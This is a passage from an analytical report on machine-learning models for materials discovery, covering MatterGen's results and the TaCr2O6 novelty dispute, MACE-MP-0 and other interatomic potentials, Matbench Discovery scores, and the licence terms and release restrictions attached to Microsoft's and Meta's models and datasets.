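With the larger dataset, MatterGen's lead shrinks to about five percentage points. Much of its improvement over earlier models came from the data, which competitors can now download.

The team also tried to address disorder, the main objection to GNoME and A-Lab. In the supplement to *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), they cite Leeman and colleagues and introduce a program that checks whether a generated crystal is just one ordered version of a known disordered crystal. The program treats two elements as interchangeable if their atomic radii differ by less than 30% and their electronegativities (how strongly they attract electrons) differ by no more than 1. In most tests the check lowered the count of new structures only a little, but in one experiment on magnets it cut the count from 248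 to 59.

The supplement also reports a test of whether MatterGen can generate real crystals that it wasn't trained on. The team kept 6,126 experimentally known structures out of the training data, then generated 10 million samples, which included matches for 2,219 of those structures, or 36%.

MatterGen's most impressive result was generating materials with a very high bulk modulus. Steel has a bulk modulus of about 160 gigapascals (GPa) and diamond about 440. The team asked for 400 GPa, a value that only two materials in the labelled data exceeded. They generated 8,192 samples and, after filtering and DFT checks, found 106 stable, unique and new structures above 400 GPa, using at most 180 DFT property calculations. With the same limit, a machine-learning search through existing structures found 40. That search slows down as it uses up the best candidates on a fixed list, whereas MatterGen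 kept finding more at an almost constant rate.

The 106 structures have 95 distinct compositions, and some may be versions of the same alloy, so they amount to fewer than 106 separate discoveries. The team examined ten at random and found mixtures of rhenium, tungsten, molybdenum and iridium, often with boron or carbon, which are familiar ingredients of very stiff materials. MatterGen still did clearly better than the search, which found only 28 compositions.

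### What Microsoft released

| Part | What is available | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two base models and seven fine-tuned ones | MIT |
| Code | Programs for training, generation and evaluation | MIT |
| Fine-tuning code | Programs for adapting a model to the user's own labelled data | MIT |
| Training data | Both training sets in the comparison above | Source databases under CC BY 4.0 |

The repository also has the laboratory measurements and the structures shown in the paper. The weights differ slightly from those used for the published results because the team retrained the models with the released code.

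Microsoft could not share about 4,400 ordered and 117,700 disordered structures from the ICSD, which requires a commercial licence. The team had kept these structures out of the training set, so outsiders can still run and retrain the model. But the program that checks for novelty needs the disordered structures to recognise known mixtures, so a user without the ICSD data is more likely to mistake a known compound for a new one.

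*AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) describes how a group of outside researchers used MatterGen, without needing Microsoft's permission, to generate oxides of hafnium and zirconium. They wanted a form that holds an electric polarization. Its energy is typically about 0.05 eV/atom above that of the most stable form, so they requested crystals near 0.1 eV/atom above the hull.

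### Excluded elements and the question of misuse

Microsoft Research lists these uses as out of scope: cells with more than 20 atoms, organic or non-crystalline materials, and crystals with noble gases, radioactive elements or elements above atomic number 84. The team removed the noble gases, technetium, promethium and all elements above 84 from the training data. Most conventional explosives are organic crystals, so these limits and the requirement that training structures lie near the hull put them outside the released model's range.

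The only stated reason for removing uranium and plutonium is in Microsoft's data summary, last updated on 4 December 2025, which attributes the exclusions and the 20-atom limit to "intended model scope and computational feasibility" (Microsoft, 2025). Nothing in the documentation supports reading the removal as a safety measure. The model card refers readers to the supplement for more on the training data, but the relevant part of the supplement, like the 2023 preprint, covers the limits on cell size and energy without mentioning the excluded elements.

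The choice of elements also makes more sense as a scientific decision. The team removed noble gases, which are mostly harmless but form few compounds, and kept beryllium, arsenic, mercury, thallium and lead, which are all toxic. By the stated rule, they also kept polonium (element 84), which is intensely radioactive. The timing also supports this explanation. The preprint and the data summary give the same total of 607,684 training structures, which suggests that the team had already removed the elements by 2023, more than a year before the release.

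*A generative model for inorganic materials design* mentions toxicity once. For the run that supplied candidates for laboratory synthesis, the team blocked 27 elements because they were toxic, expensive, hard to obtain or difficult to handle. The block applied only to that run and did not change what the model had learned.

The limits of the training data apply only to the released checkpoints, because anyone can use the published code to train or fine-tune a model on data that Microsoft left out.

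Microsoft's responsible-AI documentation contains no assessment of misuse either. The model card's "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section covers only the 20-atom limit and the small share of structures likely to be on the hull. The data summary covers data sources, copyright and personal information. Neither document mentions weapons, explosives or toxic substances. Microsoft's Azure catalogue entry, *MatterGen*, repeats the same out-of-scope uses. Microsoft may have considered misuse internally and judged it unlikely, but these documents contain no evidence of that.

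### The dispute over TaCr₂O₆

To test MatterGen in the laboratory, Zeni and colleagues generated 8,192 candidates for each of four bulk-modulus targets, from 50 to 200 GPa. They kept only oxygen-containing compounds, which are often easier to make, and removed any that were unstable or already known. Experts picked four of the remaining 75 to synthesise, and one attempt succeeded.

The supplement describes the three failures. Two samples showed no X-ray peaks, and the third matched a known manganese nickel oxide instead of the target. Other chemists had already made one of the failed targets, Cr₂MoO₆, at high pressure, but the ICSD did not list it, so it wrongly passed the novelty check.

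The successful sample was a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen had proposed for the 200 GPa target. DFT predicted 222 GPa. The team pressed a diamond tip into the sample at four points to measure its Young's modulus, Y, which is its stiffness when stretched or squeezed in one direction. They then calculated the bulk modulus, K, from

K = Y / [3(1 − 2ν)]

where ν is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched. They used a value of 0.30 from DFT. The highest reading, 202.4 GPa, gives

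K = 202.4 / [3 × (1 − 0.60)] ≈ 169 GPa

The four results ranged from 141 to 169 GPa and averaged 158. The team took the highest as their best estimate because gaps in the pressed powder would probably make the others too low. This is reasonable, but their claim to be within 20% of the 200 GPa target depends on it, because the highest result is 16% below the target and the average is 21% below.

The larger dispute is about whether the compound was new. Tantalum and chromium were mixed at random over the same positions in the sample, and the team openly described the sample as a disordered version of the prediction. In a November 2025 talk, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) argued that chemists had known of the compound for decades. Juelsholt (2026) set out the evidence the following April under the same title.

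The known compound, TaCrO₄, has equal numbers of tantalum and chromium atoms, whereas MatterGen's has two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom. Chemists first reported TaCrO₄ in 1971 and published its structure in 1972. Both it and the new sample have the rutile structure, named after a titanium mineral. Their repeating cells differ by less than 0.1% along one edge and 0.6% along another, and the oxygen positions agree within measurement error once one crystal is rotated by 90°.

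TaCrO₄ was in the reference collection that the team used to check for novelty. The check probably missed it because the program compares a generated crystal with a disordered one only if the proportion of each element agrees to within 10%. For the same amount of oxygen, TaCrO₄ contains 50% more tantalum than the generated crystal. The team could have caught the resemblance later, when they compared their X-ray pattern with eight alternative structures, but these did not include the rutile form of TaCrO₄, only another form.

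Juelsholt also disputes what the team made. He refitted their X-ray data and found a composition of Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, which is closer to the known compound than to the predicted one. He also found about 10% chromium oxide by weight as an impurity, compared with the team's 2%. The team assumed in their fit that the atoms did not vibrate at all, which is physically impossible and can distort the estimated composition. His fit is better, but it includes a correction for an instrument whose details he did not have, and he accepts that his composition could be wrong too. The starting powders contained two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, which does not show who is right, because his result implies about 1.8 in the finished sample and the team's implies about 2.1.

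Some of his criticism goes too far. He writes in his subtitle that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", but the 1972 structure was in the reference collection, not the training set. The training set did contain three ordered versions of TaCrO₄, none with the proportions MatterGen generated. He also faults MatterGen for missing the harder TaCrO₄, which has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa. The team had asked for a bulk modulus of 200 GPa, not the hardest oxide, and a high bulk modulus does not by itself make a material hard.

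Juelsholt has the stronger case on novelty, though. Nobody had reported the exact composition, but the compound belongs to a series of mixed oxides that chemists had known for about 50 years. The experiment shows that MatterGen can propose a compound that can be made and has roughly the requested stiffness, but it is poor evidence that MatterGen can discover new materials. Among the other structures Microsoft published, the only known compounds Juelsholt found were some disordered iron oxides, which the team had already identified as probable mixtures.

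He could make this case in detail because Microsoft had published the X-ray data and the settings of the original fit, whereas A-Lab's critics had to reconstruct their data from graphs. He did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publication, so his paper includes no response from them. In June 2026, Microsoft's web page *MatterGen* still called TaCr₂O₆ a "novel material" and gave the 169 GPa figure without mentioning the objection.

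### MatterSim and MatterSim-MT

The MatterGen team used another Microsoft model, the universal potential MatterSim, to relax and filter candidates before running DFT. MatterSim-v1's weights are public in two sizes, about 1 million and 5 million parameters. MatterGen's evaluation program uses the smaller one by default, so users can estimate stability without a licence for DFT software, though *MatterGen* recommends confirming the results with DFT.

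Microsoft's *Advancing AI for materials with MatterSim* announced open-source changes that make the larger version three times faster and the smaller one five times faster. It also reported that researchers had used MatterSim-v1 to screen more than 240,000 materials for their ability to conduct heat, and that partners at the University of Texas at Dallas had made one of the promising candidates, a form of tantalum phosphide. Its measured thermal conductivity was 152 watts per metre per kelvin, close to that of silicon. This time Microsoft stated that others had made the compound before and claimed only that nobody had considered it as a heat conductor.

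The same announcement introduced MatterSim-MT, a larger model that predicts magnetic and electrical properties as well as energies and forces. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*MatterSim-MT*, 2026) trained it on 35 million structures, up from 6 million for the first version. The structures cover simulated temperatures of up to 5,000 K and pressures of up to 1,000 GPa. The model can also adapt to new substances with little data. After fine-tuning on 60 snapshots of liquid water, it reproduced water's structure and motion as accurately as a model trained from scratch on 900.

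MatterSim-MT covers 89 elements, so at least five must have atomic numbers above 84. Microsoft's researchers evidently have no general rule against modelling the heavy elements they left out of MatterGen. However, the new model was less open at launch. In their May 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues promised to release the code and weights "upon publication", which left MatterSim-v1 as the version outsiders could download.

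## MACE-MP-0 and the spread of open interatomic potentials

MACE-MP-0 is a universal potential from a large collaboration led by Gábor Csányi at Cambridge. Its medium-sized version dates from 3 December 2023, four days after Google DeepMind announced GNoME. The weights are under the MIT licence, which allows any use. Within a year or so, several other groups released potentials that outperformed both MACE-MP-0 and GNoME on the field's main benchmark.

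### From neighbouring atoms to forces

MACE treats the total energy as a sum of contributions, one per atom, each depending on the atom's surroundings. *MACE-OFF* (Kovács, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes the calculation in detail for a sister model, and MACE-MP-0 works the same way.

The program links each atom to every neighbour within 6 Å, about 62 of them on average in the training data. Each atom starts with 128 learned numbers that depend only on its element, so all oxygen atoms start with the same values. The network combines each neighbour's numbers with a learned function of its distance and with spherical harmonics, which are standard functions that encode direction. It then sums the results over all neighbours, so their order doesn't matter.

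A plain sum takes the neighbours one at a time, but the energy also depends on the angles between bonds, which involve at least two neighbours. MACE therefore multiplies the sum by itself. Squaring a + b + c gives products such as ab and bc, so the square of the sum takes in every pair of neighbours, and the cube takes in every group of three. An atom with 62 neighbours has

62 × 61 × 60 / 6 = 37,820

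such groups, and the network accounts for all of them without going through them one by one.

A learned mixture of these products updates each atom's numbers, and the program repeats the process once. By then each neighbour's numbers reflect its own surroundings, so information can reach an atom from up to 12 Å away. The network turns the numbers for each atom i into an energy E_i, and the total for N atoms is

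E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N

The force on an atom is the downhill slope of this total with respect to the atom's position, r_i:

F_i = −∂E/∂r_i

If moving an atom 0.01 Å to the right would lower the total energy by 0.002 eV, for example, the force on it is about 0.2 eV/Å to the right. The program uses calculus to find the slope of the energy without moving any atoms. Doubling the number of atoms roughly doubles the work, whereas with DFT the work more than doubles.

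### Training on public relaxation data

In *A foundation model for atomistic materials chemistry*, Batatia, Benner and colleagues (2024) trained MACE-MP-0 on MPtrj, a dataset that Bowen Deng at Berkeley had put together for the earlier potential CHGNet. It holds about 1.5 million snapshots from the DFT relaxations of roughly 150,000 Materials Project crystals. The crystals span 89 elements, and 90% have fewer than 70 atoms. The network learned to predict the energy of each snapshot, the force on each atom and the stress on the cell.

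The medium MACE-MP-0 model has 4.7 million parameters and took about 2,600 GPU-hours to train, or between one and three days on the 40 to 80 Nvidia A100 chips that the team used. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, training would cost about $5,200. The Materials Project had already run the DFT calculations, which were the expensive part. The model's average errors were 0.020 eV/atom for energies and 0.045 eV/Å for forces.

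### What it could simulate

The collaborators tested MACE-MP-0 on more than 30 kinds of problem, most of them very different from the crystals it was trained on. It ran stable simulations of liquid water, molten salts, burning hydrogen, a small protein and a complete battery cell. For 12 forms of ice, its energies relative to ordinary ice differed from DFT by only about 0.004 eV on average. In a simulation of a salt crystal in water, the crystal crumbled much as it did with a potential built for that purpose.

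Another test used metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. MACE-MP-0's average error across 20,375 of them was 0.033 eV/atom. The team also simulated carbon dioxide sticking to the magnesium atoms in one framework. MACE-MP-0 predicted a bond length of 2.38 Å, against a measured 2.27 Å, and a custom-trained potential came closer with 2.23 Å. But MACE-MP-0 was much closer on the angle at which the molecule tilts. It predicted 134°, compared with 131° in experiments and 119° with the custom potential.

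### Where it failed

*A Study on the Fine-Tuning Performance of Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials (U-MLIPs)* (2025) notes that simulations using models of this kind can run smoothly and still give wrong answers. Batatia and colleagues give several examples. In a random search for structures of arsenic and in simulations of hydrogen at high pressure, atoms came very close together, and the model gave them energies that were far too low. The simulations then got stuck in arrangements that could not exist. The training data has few examples of atoms this close together.

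Forces between molecules were another weak point. In simulations of ethanol at low pressure, small errors shifted a phase transition enough to make the wrong phase stable under everyday conditions. PBE, the functional used to compute the training data, leaves out the weak long-range attraction between molecules, although users can add a standard correction for it.

Some errors come from inconsistencies in the Materials Project data. Its calculations add a correction for eight transition metals, but only if oxygen or fluorine is present, and this shifts the energy by a few electronvolts. MACE-MP-0 was trained on corrected and uncorrected results without labels to distinguish them, so Batatia and colleagues expect it to do poorly at interfaces between a metal and its oxide. The model also does not account for magnetism, though 5,186 of the training materials appear with more than one magnetic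 arrangement. Yuan and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish between systems with different total charge, and that universal potentials tend to underestimate forces away from equilibrium.

The developers fixed some of this in later versions. MACE-MP-0b improved the repulsion between close atoms, MACE-MP-0b2 improved behaviour at high pressure, and MACE-MP-0b3 improved crystal vibrations, which had been a serious weakness. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025) reports that the original model's error in vibrational free energy was 23 kJ/mol, compared with 4 for MatterSim and 2 for the newer MACE-MH-1.

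### An open crystal model and a restricted organic one

Csányi's group released MACE-OFF23, a counterpart for organic molecules, at almost the same time. It covers ten elements, including carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. The group trained it on about 950,000 arrangements of small molecules, mostly from the public SPICE dataset. The DFT used for the training data is more accurate than PBE for molecules. An updated version simulated a protein in water, a system of about 18,000 atoms. Kovács and colleagues limit its use to neutral molecules that don't react.

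Downloading the MACE-OFF weights counts as accepting the Academic Software License, which allows academic but not commercial use, according to ACEsuit's *MACE-OFF models*. MACE's *Foundation models* lists the same restriction for most of the group's later checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 | MPtrj | MIT |
| MACE-MPA-0 | MPtrj and part of Alexandria | MIT |
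| MACE-OFF23 | Mostly SPICE | Academic only |
| MACE-OMAT-0 | Meta's OMat24 | Academic only |
| MACE-MATPES-0 | MatPES, a newer set of DFT results | Academic only |
| MACE-MH-1 | OMat24 and three other sets | Academic only |

The MACE code moved from an academic licence to the more permissive MIT licence. An undated copy still carries the academic licence, but the official code was under MIT by March 2024, as is the copy kept by the chemical company BASF.

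None of these documents explains why some models have an MIT licence and others are academic-only. The terms on the training data account for part of the difference at most. The Materials Project and Alexandria allow commercial use with credit, which made the MIT licence possible for the first two models. But Meta's OMat24 data is also open, and MACE-OMAT-0 is academic-only. Cambridge has published the training set for the organic model as *Research data supporting "MACE-OFF23"*. Anyone with that data, the MIT-licensed code and enough computing time can train a close equivalent, so the restriction mainly denies non-academic users the convenience of finished weights.

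Funding doesn't clearly separate the two models either, because public money paid for much of both and both had ties to industry. MACE-MP-0's funders include the US Department of Energy, the European Union and British research councils, and the US Air Force and Navy research laboratories funded some of its authors. BASF staff were also among its authors. MACE-OFF23 had British public funding, and the drug company AstraZeneca supported two of its authors.

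Commercial interest is the best-fitting explanation for MACE-OFF23's restricted licence. Csányi was a director of Symmetric Group LLP, which "markets some MACE models commercially", according to the conflict-of-interest statement in *Accurate Crystal Structure Prediction of New 2D Hybrid Organic Inorganic Perovskites* (2024). *False Metallization in Short-Ranged Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) listed him as a partner in the firm and a shareholder in Ångström AI, which two of MACE-OFF23's authors gave as an affiliation. A free licence for everyone would leave such firms with less to sell, and drug companies are obvious customers for a model of organic molecules.

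This doesn't explain why MACE-MP-0 was an exception, since Csányi led that project too. Perhaps a model built with the Materials Project and tested by dozens of outside researchers was harder to reserve for one firm. In any case, a ban on commercial use is poor evidence that developers are worried about misuse.

### How long GNoME's lead lasted

Withholding GNoME's weights could keep Google DeepMind ahead only until someone else built a comparable model. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark that is the best public record of when that happened. The benchmark has 215,488 computer-generated test crystals, made by swapping elements in Materials Project structures. Of these, 32,942 count as stable because they lie on or below the Materials Project's convex hull. Each model gets the crystals before relaxation and has to predict which ones are stable.

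The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of crystals predicted to be stable that really are) with recall (the share of stable crystals that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MACE-MP-0 has a precision of 0.577 and a recall of 0.796, for an F1 score of 0.669. It finds about 26,000 of the 33,000 stable crystals but also wrongly labels about 19,000 unstable ones as stable. GNoME's potential finds about as many stable crystals but mislabels only about 5,000 unstable ones, for an F1 score of 0.829.

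Riebesell and colleagues' rules for the Matbench Discovery benchmark allow compliant models to train on no more than the Materials Project data from October 2022. The benchmark's leaderboard, whose newest entries date from October 2026, also lists models trained on more data, and their scores partly reflect the difference.

| Model | Training data | Date added | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 | Materials Project only | 2023 | 0.669 |
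| SevenNet-0 | Materials Project only | July 2024 | 0.724 |
| EquiformerV2, small | Materials Project only | October 2024 | 0.815 |
| eSEN-30M-MP | Materials Project only | March 2025 | 0.831 |
| EquiformerV3 | Materials Project only | April 2026 | 0.863 |
| GNoME | GNoME's own DFT results | February 2024 | 0.829 |
| Orb v2 | Larger public sets | October 2024 | 0.880 |
| EquiformerV2, medium | Larger public sets | October 2024 | 0.917 |
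| MACE-MPA-0 | Larger public sets | December 2024 | 0.852 |
| DPA-4.1-Max | Larger public sets | October 2026 | 0.935 |

Orb v2, a downloadable model, passed GNoME's score on 11 October 2024, eight months after that score was posted and less than eleven months after GNoME was announced. Meta's EquiformerV2, which drew on the new *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024), followed a week later. By December, MACE-MPA-0, available under the MIT licence, had also scored higher than GNoME.

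In March 2025, eSEN-30M-MP became the first model trained only on Materials Project data to match the score of GNoME's potential. GNoME's potential was trained on about 6 million materials and eSEN-30M-MP on about 146,000, so better networks and training had made up for a roughly 40-fold difference in data. Withholding data is therefore a weak way to control such models, since an outsider in 2025 could match GNoME's score with data that was public before GNoME's launch.

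So on this measure, withholding the weights preserved a lead of less than a year. Google DeepMind may now have better models that it has never submitted. As of October 2026, a version of DPA-4.1-Max leads with a score of 0.935, only slightly above EquiformerV2's score two years earlier. The best score for a model trained only on Materials Project data is 0.863.

A potential with a high F1 score can still be poor at simulation. The leaderboard also measures errors in predicting how crystal vibrations carry heat, where lower is better. The medium EquiformerV2 scores 1.771 and Orb v2 1.734, far worse than MACE-MP-0's 0.682. Both newer models predict forces directly instead of calculating them from the slope of the energy. DPA-4.1-Max, which uses the slope, scores 0.081. GNoME has no score on this test, and outsiders can't run its potential to get one.

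### Other open and commercial potentials

SevenNet's developers adopted most of the settings that Google DeepMind had published for GNoME's potential. They simplified one part of the network, which reduced the network's parameters from 16.24 million to 0.84 million, and trained it on MPtrj. SevenNet scored 0.724, well below GNoME but better than MACE-MP-0.

Unlike MACE, Orb has no built-in rule that rotating a crystal must rotate the forces with it. It learns this approximately from rotated examples, and leaving out the rule makes the network simpler and faster for large systems. Orb v3, added in April 2025, scored 0.905 and went back to computing forces from the slope of the energy.

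Microsoft released MatterSim's weights but not its training data, which Matbench Discovery's *MatterSim v1 5M* describes as a large, closed dataset. Users can run the model but can't inspect the data or use it to train a competing model.

The commercial service Matlantis keeps both the weights and the training set of its potential, PFP, private. The training set includes molecules and surfaces as well as crystals. Batatia and colleagues, who developed MACE-MP-0, called PFP the most general potential for simulating atoms in motion before theirs, although it covered 72 elements to MACE-MP-0's 89. Customers pay to run PFP on the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse a customer or withdraw a version. Batatia and colleagues gave up both options when they published MACE-MP-0's weights.

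### Copies in simulation software

MACE-MP-0 is now available beyond its developers' own page. MACE connects to LAMMPS and OpenMM, two programs that many laboratories use to simulate atoms, and the pretrained models also run in a third program, ASH, through its *MACE interface*. In January 2026, about two years after the model's release, OpenKIM (2026), a public library of interatomic potentials, added the medium version with a permanent identifier. Any simulation program that follows the library's standard can now load it. OpenKIM also provides a ready-made software package for people who have trouble installing the machine-learning parts.

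GitHub also held 194 separate copies of the code in October 2024, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms. These may not include the weights, but the weights are small files that users keep on their own machines. To recall the model, its developers would have to persuade OpenKIM, every group with a copy and every user to delete it, and the MIT licence gives them no obvious grounds to insist.

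Releasing a better model doesn't withdraw the old one. Since version 0.3.10, the MACE software has loaded MACE-MPA-0 by default, but users can still load MACE-MP-0 by adding one word to the command. This helps anyone who wants to reproduce earlier results, but it also keeps the model's known faults in circulation. In November 2026, *Machine learning interatomic potentials and orientational defects in polymers* (2026) still listed MACE-MP-0 among its models, next to MACE-OFF23. The academic-only weights are no easier to withdraw, since a single line of code loads them too.

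## Meta: open datasets, conditions on the weights

MACE-MP-0 was trained on calculations that the Materials Project had already run. Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) division ran its own, on a scale few universities could afford, and released the results. Its OMat24 dataset of inorganic crystals came out in October 2024 and its OMol25 dataset of molecules in May 2025. Both are under CC BY 4.0, which requires only that users give credit. FAIR placed more restrictions on the models it trained on this data, including the universal potential UMA. To download the weights, users must identify themselves and accept a list of forbidden uses, and Meta does not offer the newer models in some countries.

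### OMat24: crystals pushed out of shape

Potentials trained on relaxation data such as MPtrj tend to underestimate the forces on atoms far from their resting positions, which researchers call softening. If the true force on an atom is 1 eV/Å, a softened potential might predict 0.8. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* describes how the FAIR team tried to correct this by running calculations on crystals in many distorted states.

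They started with relaxed crystals from Alexandria, which held about 4.5 million materials, and distorted them in three ways:

- They shifted the atoms at random, typically by about half an ångström in each direction, and stretched or squeezed the cell by a few per cent. They made 500 versions of each crystal and kept five, with a preference for those that an earlier model rated as lower in energy.
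- They ran short DFT simulations of 50 steps at 1,000 K or 3,000 K.
- They distorted crystals more gently, let DFT relax them again, and kept every step along the way.

The dataset contains 118 million structures with their energies, forces and stresses, almost 80 times as many as MPtrj. Most have fewer than 20 atoms, and together they cover most of the periodic table.

OMat24 is not a list of candidate materials like GNoME's. It includes only about 45,000 relaxations, which the team says add no new information about stable structures. It also has PBE's errors, and every calculation starts with the magnetic atoms aligned, which isn't always the lowest-energy arrangement. For 423 known compounds, OMat24's settings gave formation energies that differed from the Materials Project's by 0.0135 eV/atom on average, so users have to correct for the difference before combining the two datasets.

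OMat24's value is as training data, and other groups adopted it quickly. According to the May 2026 version of the paper, all the top models on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard had used OMat24 since its release. That is Meta's own account, but a paper by outside researchers, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), also credits the dataset with underpinning much of the recent progress in large materials models. The FAIR team also gave openness as a reason for the project. They complained that other scientists can neither build on nor independently replicate results from proprietary data, and cited GNoME as an example.

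### OMol25: 6.6 billion core-hours of molecules

PBE is a poor choice for many questions about molecules. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 140 million calculations made with a more accurate functional, ωB97M-V. They cover the first 83 elements, in structures of up to 350 atoms with charges from −10 to +10. Most earlier collections held only small, neutral organic molecules. The first version, released in May 2025, had about 100 million calculations, and the team added 40 million more after users pointed out weaknesses.

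The team used at least 14 methods to produce the structures. For proteins, they cut out the pocket around a bound molecule, capped the loose ends, and simulated its motion for about a nanosecond. For electrolytes, such as the liquids in batteries, they simulated a box of liquid and cut out each ion with the molecules around it. For many chemical reactions, a program pushed together the atoms that should bond, pulled apart those that should separate, and recorded the path. MACE-MP-0 supplied the energies and forces for these reaction simulations, so an open model helped generate training data for later models. Csányi, who led the MACE-MP-0 project, also co-authored OMol25.

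Another author is Michael Taylor of Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. Taylor wrote Architector, the program that built most of the dataset's metal complexes, in which other molecules surround a metal atom. In Los Alamos's *Los Alamos contributes to unprecedented dataset to train AI models* (2025), Taylor estimates that chemistry explored with Architector makes up as much as a third of OMol25. The dataset includes about 20,000 structures for each of the 17 rare-earth elements. Levine and colleagues present this work as general chemistry, with uses such as catalysis and energy, and do not connect it with weapons.

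The whole dataset took 6.6 billion core-hours, where one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour. The average is

6,600,000,000 / 140,000,000 ≈ 47 core-hours per calculation

Reproducing the dataset would cost about $66 million at an assumed price of one US cent per core-hour. Meta probably paid much less, because nearly all the calculations ran on its servers when they would otherwise have been idle. In *Meta releases new data set, AI model*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2025) quotes Sam Blau of Berkeley Lab, a senior author of the dataset's paper, as saying that it took two orders of magnitude more computing than any academic dataset.

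Training on OMol25 made potentials much more accurate for molecules. One test compares each method's energies for 150 strained shapes of three molecules with those from a more accurate quantum calculation that requires far more computing. MACE-MP-0, which was trained only on crystals, has an average error of 26.6 kcal/mol. A small FAIR model trained on OMol25 has an average error of 0.9 kcal/mol, about the same as DFT with ωB97M-V. The model takes a fraction of a second per structure, while DFT takes about half an hour.

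### How UMA combines five datasets

UMA, short for Universal Models for Atoms, is a family of potentials that FAIR trained on about half a billion structures. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues combined five datasets and sampled some more often than others (*UMA*, 2025).

| Dataset | Contents | Sampling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OMat24 | Inorganic crystals | 4 |
| OMol25 | Molecules | 4 |
| OMC25 | Molecular crystals, in which whole molecules repeat | 2 |
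| OC20 | Molecules on the surfaces of catalysts | 1 |
| ODAC25 | Metal–organic frameworks for capturing carbon dioxide | 1 |

OMat24 uses PBE and OMol25 uses ωB97M-V, so the same atoms have different energies in each dataset. UMA therefore takes an extra input that specifies which dataset's DFT settings its predictions should match. Users also supply the total charge and the number of unpaired electrons.

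A network that covers this much chemistry needs many parameters, but simulations need a fast one. The team solved this with a "mixture of linear experts". Each expert k is a table of weights W_k, and the network blends them in proportions α_k:

y = α₁W₁x + α₂W₂x + … = (α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …)x

The proportions depend on the elements present, the charge, the number of unpaired electrons and the chosen dataset. None of these change as the atoms move, so the program can merge the experts' tables once and use the result for the whole simulation. If two experts have the values 2 and 4 for one connection, and the proportions are 0.75 and 0.25, the merged value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. The medium model, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters but uses about 50 million for any one structure. The small model, UMA-S, has 150 million and uses 6 million. In a day of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, UMA-S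 can simulate 1.4 nanoseconds of motion for 1,000 atoms.

Combining the data did not always help. Small models without the experts did worse on the combined data than models trained on one dataset each, and adding the experts only let them match those models. Large models benefited more, making smaller errors in most areas and becoming less prone to memorise the training data. After further training on Materials Project and Alexandria data, UMA-M scored 0.929 on Matbench Discovery, barely above the 0.925 of FAIR's own crystal specialist. Its lead was much larger on catalysts, where it found the best position for a molecule on a surface in 72% of cases, compared with 61% for the previous best model.

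UMA also has limits. It links only atoms within 6 Å of each other, so if a molecule starts 7 Å from a surface, the model treats the two as not interacting. It also handles each charge as a separate category and can't reliably generalize to charges absent from its training data.

### The terms compared

The table compares Meta's terms for the data with those for the two sets of weights.

| Term | OMat24 and OMol25 data | OMat24 weights | OMol25 and UMA weights |
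|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 | OMat24 License, 23 October 2024 | FAIR Chemistry License v1, 14 May 2025 |
| Identity | No condition in the licence | Contact information | Full legal name, date of birth, and organisation with corporate identifiers |
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passing on copies or modified versions | Allowed with credit | Allowed under the same licence | Allowed under the same licence |
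| Military, nuclear, espionage and ITAR-related uses | No condition | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Guns, illegal weapons and weapon development | No condition | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Illegal drugs and controlled substances | No condition | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Countries | No condition in the licence | None stated | No downloads in China, Russia, Belarus or comprehensively sanctioned places |
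| Breach | Licence ends | Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the weights | Same as for OMat24 |

ITAR refers to the US rules on exports of military goods and know-how. Both licences for the weights also require users to follow trade-control laws and to acknowledge the models in publications. FAIR's code for training and running the OMat24 models is under the MIT licence.

The list of forbidden uses barely changed between the two versions. Much of it is irrelevant to a program that returns energies and forces. For example, Meta prohibits users of the OMat24 models from generating spam, fake reviews and child-abuse material. The wording looks like a general policy for AI products, reused without changes for chemistry. The entries on weapons and drugs come under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, and their scope is unclear. "Nuclear industries or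 applications" could include work on safer fuel for civilian reactors. The entry on controlled substances could cover many prescription painkillers, although FAIR names drug discovery as one of UMA's purposes. The list does not name explosives or chemical or biological weapons, but most such work would fall under the bans on weapon development, military use or illegal activity.

The main changes in 2025 were the more detailed identity form and the country restrictions. Meta also dropped a sentence describing the models as available "for research use", which did not fit well with its permission for commercial use.

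The country limits seem to apply to downloads from Meta but not to later sharing. Meta states on UMA's download page that the model is available through the hosting site Hugging Face everywhere except the listed places. But the licence grants "worldwide" rights and doesn't mention China, Russia or Belarus. A licensed user in France could apparently send the weights to a colleague in China without breaking the licence, provided trade law allowed it. OMol25's download page has a similar notice and also leads to the dataset, so Meta may limit its own distribution of the data in the same way. But CC BY 4.0 lets anyone who has the data post a copy elsewhere.

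Meta kept its May 2025 licence for the models it released in 2026, UMA-S-1.2 and its successor, UMA-S-1.2.1. Wood and colleagues added UMA-S-1.2 to their paper in March 2026. Meta also extended OMol25 with a polymer dataset, OPoly26, again under CC BY 4.0. Meta's UMA page lists small and medium models but not the large one, UMA-L, which the team built mainly to study how accuracy grows with model size.

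### What Meta can enforce

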